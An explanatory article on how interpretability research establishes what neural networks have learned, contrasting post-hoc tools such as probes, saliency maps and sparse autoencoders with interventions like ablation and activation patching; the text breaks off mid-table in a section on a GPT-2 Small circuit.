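# Controlled experiments versus post-hoc explanation for establishing what neural networks have learned

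## What does it mean to say that a network has learned something?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers. A training procedure runs the program on examples and adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Developers choose the examples and the procedure, but they do not write the rule the network ends up with, and often they do not know it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what networks have learned.

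Researchers use two broad kinds of methods to study what a network has learned. Some methods score the parts of an input by importance or look for familiar concepts among the network's internal numbers. Others are experiments, in which a researcher changes something and measures what happens. Both kinds lead to claims that "the network has learned X", but this can mean quite different things depending on the evidence behind it.

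### Inside a trained network

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next. The network computes them in a series of layers, each of which uses activations from earlier layers to compute new ones. The last layer gives the output, such as a label for a photo or, in a language model, a probability for every possible next word.

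Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads that move information between positions in a text. For each word, a head computes three vectors (lists of numbers) called the query, key and value. The match between one word's query and another word's key determines how much weight the other word gets, and the head's output for a word is the weighted sum of the values. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, advise against inferring what a head does from these weights, partly because researchers have switched off many heads in trained models with little visible effect on performance.

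A network's answers on its training data may not show what it has learned. Suppose a classifier that sorts photos into "cow" and "not cow" is trained on a collection in which every cow stands on grass and no other photo has any grass in it. A network that detects cows and a network that detects grass would give identical answers on the whole collection, and also on photos held back for testing if those come from the same source. Telling the two apart by their behaviour requires an out-of-distribution input, which is one of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a cow on a beach or an empty meadow.

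Real networks have this problem too. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the science of training, cites models that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models scored well on standard test data with the help of crude syntactic shortcuts, then failed on sentences that researchers had built to break those shortcuts. A network can even score perfectly on its training examples when there is no rule to learn. Millière and Buckner point to experiments in which networks fitted huge sets of randomly labelled data, which they could only memorise.

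### Four claims in one sentence

Saying that the classifier "has learned cows" may mean that it follows the rule on new inputs, outputting "cow" for a cow on a beach and "not cow" for an empty meadow. This is a claim about behaviour, so researchers can check it without looking inside the network. But the claim is always relative to some range of inputs, and a classifier that labels cows correctly on beaches may still fail on snow.

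Saying that a network has learned "cow" can mean that its activations can be used to tell whether a photo contains a cow. To test this, a researcher records the activations at some layer for thousands of photos and trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict from them whether each photo contains a cow. If the probe does well on new photos, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract.

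A network that labels every cow correctly may still have layers from which a simple probe cannot read the label. The output contains the label, but a middle layer might hold only evidence about muzzle, hide and hooves, which later layers combine in a way the probe cannot reproduce.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, so that its answer depends on it. Being able to read the information from the activations does not establish this. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Suppose our classifier answers by the grass alone. Early layers may well still pass along the outline of the cow, allowing a probe to find "cow" with high accuracy, but erasing the outline from the activations would not change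 the classifier's answer.

A simple probe can predict a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with more than 97% accuracy, and people often report this by saying that BERT "encodes" parts of speech. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for caution. Probes of similar capacity also reach high accuracy on control tasks with random labels, so some of the score may come from the probe memorising labels. And how easily a probe can extract a property did not correlate with how much the property matters to the model's performance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the test behind this finding, which uses a probe to locate the directions in activation space that carry the property, removes them, and measures how far performance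 falls.

According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories imply that a network *represents* cows only if an activation pattern carries information about cows, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can be wrong. For example, a cow-shaped boulder should be able to put the network into its "cow" state by mistake. Ordinary probing provides evidence only about the first requirement.

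The most demanding claim is that the network computes its answer by a particular algorithm. Two classifiers can both use a cow's shape and still work differently. Suppose both score cow shape from 0 to 10. The shape-only classifier outputs "cow" when this score is above 5. The additive classifier also scores grass from 0 to 10, and outputs "cow" when the two scores sum to more than 12. For a cow in a meadow, with shape 8 and grass 7, both output "cow". If the shape score is set to zero, both switch to "not cow", so both use shape. But for a cow on a beach, with shape 8 and grass 0, the shape-only classifier still outputs "cow", while the additive one outputs "not cow" because its scores sum to only 8.

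The additive classifier also shows that the four claims do not form a simple progression. It uses the cow's shape and classifies empty meadows correctly, but it does not follow the rule "cow" on new inputs.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, similarly distinguish asking which properties a network represents and uses from asking which operations it performs on them. The second question raises its own difficulty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) grants that a sufficiently complicated translation can make a network match an algorithm that, intuitively, it does not implement. The paper's discussion of a child's competence suggests a check. If a child has internalised a general method for comparing pairs of objects, the method should also work on a new version of the task with unfamiliar shapes. If the child fails there,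 we conclude that the original test did not measure the competence we had in mind. The beach photo tests the cow classifier in the same way.

### Explanations, experiments and the word "post-hoc"

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained network using a tool that examines its inputs, outputs or internals, without testing the description by an intervention. For the cow classifier, it might be a heat map highlighting the grass, a probe's accuracy, or a written note that a certain unit responds to pasture. Such an explanation can be true, but it can also sound convincing without being faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the network computes.

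In a controlled experiment, researchers change one factor, hold the rest fixed, and measure the effect against a baseline. This method relies on an account of causation that philosophers call interventionism. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while all other variables stay fixed.

An experimenter can intervene in three places. One is the input, where the experimenter can cut a cow out of a photo of a meadow, paste it onto a beach, and see whether the network's label changes. Pasting leaves a seam around the animal that could itself change the label, so a careful experimenter also pastes the same cow onto a different meadow and compares the beach photo with that one instead of with the original.

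A researcher can instead intervene inside the network, keeping the photo the same and changing the activations part-way through the computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, a researcher could copy what a layer computed for the beach into the run on the meadow photo and measure how far the score for "cow" drops. Researchers can also edit the weights directly.

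Finally, developers could retrain the classifier from scratch with the same settings, but on a collection where half the cows stand on sand. This would help show why the network came to rely on grass, which no experiment on the finished network can show directly. Biderman and colleagues describe a finished model as a snapshot of a process, and complain that most researchers ask why a model gave a certain output rather than why it developed the behaviour at all.

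"Post-hoc" is confusing here because it has two meanings. Biderman and colleagues use it for whatever happens after training, including later fixes to a model's behaviour. Other writers use it to suggest that an explanation is untested. Barez and colleagues come close to using both senses at once. They contrast post-hoc methods with methods built into training, then observe that post-hoc methods generally give no causal evidence about the concepts they find.

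Activation patching shows why "post-hoc" in the sense of "after training" should be kept separate from "post-hoc" in the sense of "untested." It is applied to a finished network, but it is still a test, because researchers intervene on the network and measure the result. Work done during training can also be untested. A researcher who saves a copy of the cow classifier every hour during training and plots how well a probe can find grass in each copy is studying training as it happens, but has not tested anything by intervention.

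### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, and interpretability researchers have adopted the scheme to describe what their evidence can support. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) lists the levels as association (what do I learn from seeing this?), intervention (what happens if I do this?) and counterfactual (what would have happened had I acted differently?). Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives everyday examples of the first two levels. What a symptom indicates about a disease is a question of association, and whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin is a question of intervention. Records about symptoms, however many, cannot answer the aspirin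 question without further assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to a language model's refusal of harmful requests. Here *h* stands for the activations at some layer, in whatever coordinates the researcher has chosen, and *y* for whether the model refuses.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether the activations *h* at a chosen layer predict refusal *y*, that is, whether p(*y* | *h*) differs from p(*y*). A positive result shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as whether the prompt mentions a weapon, and this could cause both the activations at the chosen layer and the refusal, even if those activations have no effect on the refusal.

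At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites *h* with a chosen value *h′*, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares p(*y* | do(*h* = *h′*)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. The "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than just observing it. If refusals go up, then intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. That does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). Barez and colleagues make the same point about a well-known result, a single direction in activation space that steers models towards or away from refusing. Other structures that matter to refusal may exist alongside it, unidentified. Identifiability is the problem of whether the evidence singles out one explanation or fits several, and moving from observation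 to experiment does not by itself solve it.

A counterfactual question is about a single case. For example, when a prompt has got past a model's defences, a researcher might ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer supports a claim about that run only. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model, which is an explicit account of how the relevant variables depend on one another.

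Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary activation patching reaches only the level of intervention, because the experimenter has not specified what stays fixed in the individual case. This seems too strict for claims about raw activations. When a network's weights are known and its random seed is fixed, anyone can rerun the same prompt with one vector replaced and see what the network would have produced. The objection is stronger when the claim concerns a concept, as in "the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful". The experimenter must then decide which change to the activations counts as recognising harm and nothing else, and rerunning the prompt does not settle that.

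The four claims about the cow classifier fit this scheme reasonably well. Readability is a claim about association. Use is a claim about interventions, and so is a claim about the algorithm, which must correctly predict the results of many different interventions. Rule-following fits less neatly, because ordinary beach photos give some evidence of it, but only an edited photo isolates the effect of the background.

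Published claims about what networks have learned are often worded more strongly than the evidence justifies. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of claim each method supports with the level the wording suggests. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Typical cases were probe results reported with the verb "encodes" and patching results reported as having found "the circuit". The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases like these are not counted as overstatements. Language models labelled the claims and agreed with one another only moderately. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not the reliability of the findings. Lack of space in abstracts does not seem to be the cause, since the rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% in the rest of the papers.

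## Do post-hoc explanation tools describe the trained network?

Most post-hoc explanations of neural networks come from attribution methods, probes or sparse autoencoders. All of these tools return a result for any network, including an untrained one with random weights. Researchers can therefore easily check whether a tool's result for a trained network differs from its result for an untrained one.

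### Attribution

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For image classifiers, researchers usually draw the scores over the pixels as a heat map, called a saliency map.

The simplest score is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input feature changes very slightly. Suppose a classifier adds a score for cow shape, *s*, to a score for grass, *g*, and caps the total at 10, so that *f*(*s*, *g*) = min(*s* + *g*, 10). A photo with shape 8 and grass 7 gets the maximum of 10. A tiny change to either feature leaves the output at 10, so both gradients are zero even though the classifier depends on both features, an effect researchers call saturation.

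Integrated gradients get around saturation by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input, which stands for the absence of the features, to the real input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give a formula that amounts to this for feature *i*:

IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x̄ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

Here *x* is the input, *x̄* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of no shape and no grass, the point α along the path has shape 8α and grass 7α. The total reaches the cap when 15α = 10, at α = 2/3. Both gradients are 1 up to that point and 0 after it, so the integral is 2/3 for each feature. Shape therefore gets 8 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3 and grass gets 7 × 2/3 ≈ 4.7. The two scores sum to 10, the classifier's full output.

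Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the same 10 points differently. The method adds the features to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. Shape adds 8 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after grass, for an average of 5.5. Grass adds 7 if it comes first and 2 if it comes after shape, for an average of 4.5. The number of orders grows so quickly with the number of features that practical tools approximate the average.

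Each of these numbers is right by its own definition, but none is the effect of removing the grass from this photo, which would lower the score by 2, from 10 to 8. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the general criticism that attribution often measures local sensitivity, which need not match the effect of an intervention that people care about.

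### Probes

Most probes are linear. A linear probe computes **w**·*h* + *b*, where *h* is a layer's activations, and predicts "cow" when the result is positive. Training the probe means choosing the weights **w** and the constant *b*.

Probes test whether a simple rule can read a property from a layer. How impressive 80% accuracy is depends on the baseline, which is usually guessing or always naming the most common label. Almost anything that preserves some information about the input will beat these baselines.

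### Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

A probe can only look for a concept that the researcher already has in mind. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find concepts without the researcher specifying them first. They are based on the idea, called superposition, that a layer can represent more concepts than it has activations. The layer would do this by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, which works as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

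An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature values, *z* = σ(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc), where σ sets most of the values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as *x̂* = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec, a weighted sum of directions with one direction per feature. Training adjusts both to bring *x̂* close to *x* while keeping few features active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used SAEs that decompose activation vectors of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time in their main comparisons.

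The features come without names, so researchers have language models label them. For each feature, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 passages that activated it most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini write a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A separate copy of the model then received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and had to predict which ones did. The feature's interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions; random guessing would score about 0.5. A high score shows that the feature responds to something people can describe, but not that the network uses the feature or that the feature depends on training.

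### Saliency maps of random networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the weights a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same when the weights change cannot describe what the weights encode. In a linear model *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, for example, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so an explanation based on the gradient must change when the weights do.

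Another experiment used the same architectures, trained on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training examples, reaching over 95% accuracy on them, but did no better than guessing on new images. If explanation maps describe the trained network, they should look different for these networks than for networks that learned the real task.

Plain gradients changed in both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly responded to the randomised weights. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, although the signed scores lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradient by the input (minus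 the baseline), which keeps the picture visible whatever the network computes.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that edges attract the human eye, so a map that follows them tends to look right.

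*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome of the test depends on the task. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave maps visibly different from those of a random network, so it passed. In a photo of a single bird, the test can hardly distinguish a faithful map from an edge map, because both may trace the bird. The two-object result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but someone looking at a map of the single bird still cannot tell whether it is doing so there.

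### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the activations of several versions of each. One version was the normal trained model. Others had random weights, either the model's weights before training or random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the input, so no word had the same vector twice.

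In the largest model, label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The scores differed more between trained and random versions in small models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

A random network can have features with sensible labels because it still turns the same word into the same vector every time. If its input is a sum of a few directions out of many, multiplying that input by a random matrix gives another such sum. An SAE can then find a feature for "Tuesday" that a labelling model describes well. Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may also make their inputs look sparser, but the experiments leave open whether this effect or the preservation of existing sparsity matters more in transformers.

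Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. It records how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens (words or pieces of words). In trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features, whereas in random models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. SAEs therefore did pick up something produced by training, which the average label score missed. Heap and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that SAEs capture only what a random network contains. Other SAE researchers seem to have accepted the result. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others that the finding is valid but that the labelling procedure partly explains it.

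### Randomising the autoencoder instead

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. If a partly random SAE scores as well as a normal one, the scores are poor evidence that SAE training has found the network's own features.

The first tests used synthetic activations built from known features, so the recovered features could be checked against the true ones. Three of the four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. The exception was TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest feature values. TopK also did best on a harder benchmark with correlated features, which measured the average similarity between each true feature and its closest match. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, TopK scored 0.64 or 0.83, depending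 on *k*, and the other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50.

A decomposition can reconstruct data well using the wrong features because more than one set of directions can describe the same data. For example, a position on a map can be given as distances north and east or as distances north-east and north-west. Sparsity is supposed to single out one set of directions, but Korznikov and colleagues note that, under weak conditions, classical results on this kind of decomposition do not guarantee this.

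The experiments on real language models used three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its directions at random values while the encoder learns. The frozen encoder stays random while the decoder learns, so random projections determine when each feature is active. The soft-frozen decoder's directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

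Besides label scores, the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were compared on probing and causal editing. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a sentiment, from other examples, and trains a probe on that feature alone. The editing test copies feature values from a run on "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

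In the main results, the baselines scored nearly the same as fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The table gives more detail for one common SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
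| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did much worse at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did worse at probing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with frozen variants 30 times, over three layers in two models. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

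The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02, so training can still move a direction much closer to a useful one. This freedom does not fully explain the decoder's scores, because when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which roughly halves the reachable similarity, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

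An edit that did nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because it would fail entirely to change the target fact but would preserve the others. On a deeper Gemma layer and on Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the frozen ones 0.48 to 0.52. No SAE was editing much in these cases, so the similar scores provide little evidence about random features.

### Are the scores themselves any good?

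Other work from 2026 suggests that the benchmarks are part of the problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. On the one-feature probing test, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which lowers the threshold, but that gap was not statistically significant in their own test either.

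Chanin found a more serious problem than noise in two standard metrics, which could decline as an SAE trained for longer, as though an untrained SAE were better. The most reliable alternative was a version of the probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even with this version it was hard to tell variants of one SAE design apart.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar insensitivity to the amount of training data. In one comparison, an SAE trained on 500 million tokens scored 0.68 on one-feature probing, compared with 0.71 for one trained on 5 million, and both scored 0.49 on causal editing. Only the label score rose clearly with more data, from 0.69 to 0.78. The editing scores are again about what an edit with no effect would get.

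Chanin's audit makes the result of Korznikov and colleagues less conclusive, because noisy benchmarks may be hiding a real advantage of trained SAEs. It also weakens the earlier case for SAEs, which relied on the same benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines, use several seeds and report the gap on each metric.

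### Dead salmon and random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

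Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran the equivalent experiment for language models. They gave BERT fully random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Then they looked for correlations between the sentiment of the review and each layer's principal components, the main axes along which its activations vary. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

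Méloux and colleagues point out that correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is less likely to be luck, because even a random network gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

Their remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher picks a score, such as probe accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. Next the researcher makes *B* copies of the network with fresh random weights, trains a new probe on each, and computes the same score. The p-value is

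*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, because a trained network no different from the random ones would still have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. Once the trained network beats all 20, a wider gap between it and the random networks cannot lower the p-value, so researchers should also report the size of the gap. Twenty random networks are just enough to get below the customary threshold of 0.05 in a single test. Someone testing all twelve layers of BERT with a simple correction for multiple tests would need a p-value of at most 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 random networks.

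Méloux and colleagues ran the test with 100 random networks on three kinds of probe. For film-review sentiment, every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap did grow in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. Part-of-speech probes are known to do well on BERT, but much of the information they use is already available from the word embeddings and is preserved through random layers.

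The third probe used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced that to about 38% by the final layer, while the trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings and finished well above the random baseline. The model had learned some geography, but a large part of it was already in the embeddings.

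What the test can show depends on which parts of the network are randomised. Randomising everything tests whether training contributed at all, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything. Shuffled labels or partly trained copies of the network provide other comparisons. Even if the trained network scores clearly higher than every random network, this shows only that training made the property easier to read, and the network may still not use it. Interventions also need random networks for comparison, since some causal methods produce explanations for those networks too.

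### What the tools are still good for

One defence of the tools is that they described the random networks correctly. Random BERT does carry information about sentiment, and an SAE that finds a "Tuesday" feature in a random transformer may be describing it accurately. Heap and colleagues make this point themselves. The defence supports the claim that information can be read from a layer, but showing that the network has *learned* something requires measuring how far the trained network's result exceeds the random one's.

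Morcos and Leavitt defend a more modest use of interpretability methods, which is to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Méloux and colleagues likewise exempt exploratory work from their framework. On this view, a saliency map that highlights the grass around a cow is a reason to test the network on a photo of a cow on a beach, and a misleading map wastes one experiment. A random-network test cannot settle how good such suggestions are, for instance to someone auditing a model for hidden behaviour, because that is a separate empirical question.

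Better baselines also resolve many of these problems. Token spread distinguishes trained from random transformers where label scores fail, and the geography probe's result holds up under a demanding comparison. Heap and colleagues note earlier work on models trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suspect that language is harder because rare words already correspond to meaningful concepts before any network processes them.

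Madsen and colleagues draw the more radical conclusion that ordinary training never creates an interface that explanation tools can reliably use afterwards. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, and their last author, Julius Adebayo, led the 2018 saliency test. Their own model, Steerling-8B, makes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, which training shapes along with the rest of the model. The company reports average benchmark scores within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. Even if that performance is acceptable, the approach offers no way to explain networks already trained without it.

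## How does an experiment inside a network work?

A probe or a saliency map can suggest that a network relies on some piece of information, and researchers can test this by intervening on the activations. The result depends heavily on what they replace the original activations with.

### Ablation

The obvious way to ablate a component, such as an attention head, is to replace its output with zero. The later layers still process that zero as they would any other value, and it may be one they never normally receive.

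Suppose the cow classifier contains a brightness unit whose value always lies between 9 and 11, and the classifier outputs "cow" when the shape score plus this unit exceeds 15. This is close to the rule "shape above 5". If a researcher sets the brightness unit to zero, the sum can never exceed 10, so the classifier stops recognising cows. The unit looks essential even though it carries no information about cows. Mean ablation, which sets the unit to its average value of 10, leaves nearly every answer unchanged.

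Transformers are prone to this problem because every component adds its output to a shared set of activations, called the residual stream, which later components read. Zeroing an irrelevant component can therefore disturb relevant ones later in the network, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains. That paper reduced language models to the components needed for a task, and it had to keep more of them to maintain performance when it used zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which used zero ablation, reran its main experiments with mean ablation as a check.

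Replacing a unit's value with its average can give the network a value the unit never takes. If a unit is 10 for photos with cows and 0 for all others, and half the photos contain cows, its average is 5. Resample ablation instead uses the unit's value from another input, chosen at random. That value is realistic, but it carries information about the other input. If both photos contain cows, the swap leaves the answer unchanged, so researchers average over many draws. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that reduces the model's performance least, so that any remaining drop cannot be due to a badly chosen constant.

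### Activation patching

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it matters for. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The activations reflect that the sentence is in English, that it mentions the Colosseum and that it is about a location. Ablating a component that processes any of this information could make the model answer incorrectly.

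Activation patching is more selective because it uses two prompts, and the difference between them determines what the experiment tests. If the first prompt is "The Colosseum is in", the second could change only the landmark ("The Louvre is in") or only the language (an Italian translation). Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would locate the components that select which fact about the landmark to recall.

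The experiment needs three runs. On the clean run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" while the researcher saves its activations. On the contrasting run, it processes "The Louvre is in". The third run repeats the contrasting run, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of one layer at the landmark's name, with the value saved from the clean run. If the output moves towards "Rome", the copied activation carried information about the landmark.

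To measure the movement, researchers usually use logits, the scores a language model gives to every possible next word before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the contrasting run and 2 after patching. The share of the gap that the patch restores is

(patched − contrasting) / (clean − contrasting) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%

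The shares restored by patching different activations need not add up to 100%, because the same information may pass through several layers in turn, and patching any one of them could restore 75%.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this logit difference to probabilities because components contribute to logits roughly by addition. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can mislead. Suppose a patch damages the model so that it no longer favours either city. The gap goes from −1 to 0, and the formula gives a restoration of 25%. Looking at the two logits separately would show whether "Rome" had gone up or "Paris" had gone down.

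Copying a clean activation into the contrasting run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a contrasting activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Suppose a classifier outputs "cow" only when its muzzle detector and its hoof detector are both active. Copying the muzzle detector's value from a cow photo into a run on an empty meadow does not change the output, because the hoof detector is still inactive. Copying the meadow value into the run on the cow photo stops the classifier from outputting "cow". If either detector were enough by itself, the first copy would produce "cow" and the second would leave the output unchanged.

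*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, states that when a patch leaves the output unchanged, the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. The muzzle detector is a counterexample, since it holds relevant information, but patching it alone cannot restore the answer. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) derives which interactions between components researchers cannot detect by patching one place at a time.

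A component can be sufficient to restore a model's output without being the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the pair. Copying the neuron's output from the "Nobel Peace" run into a contrasting run restores "Prize" completely, because that output already includes the effect of what the head copied. Copying the head's output in the other direction, from the contrasting run into the "Nobel Peace" run, would show that the head is also part of the mechanism.

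### A circuit in GPT-2 Small

Researchers can combine many such experiments into a claim about how a network performs a whole task. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Barez and colleagues list the study among those that extended circuit research to language models.

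In the task, called indirect object identification, the model must predict the next word after an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple method is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, GPT-2 Small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, reports an accuracy of about 80%, presumably because the correct name must outscore every other word, not just the repeated name.

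Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Ordinary patching lets a change spread to everything downstream, so they developed path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another chosen component. Their contrasting prompts were the same sentences with three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. They patched the direct path from each head to the output and found that only a few late heads had a large effect.

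Three of these heads raised the score of the right name and attended mostly to "Mary". Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they computed what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers, then looked for the earlier heads that direct the name movers' attention, and repeated the process until they had 26 heads in seven groups.

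| Heads | Role in the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
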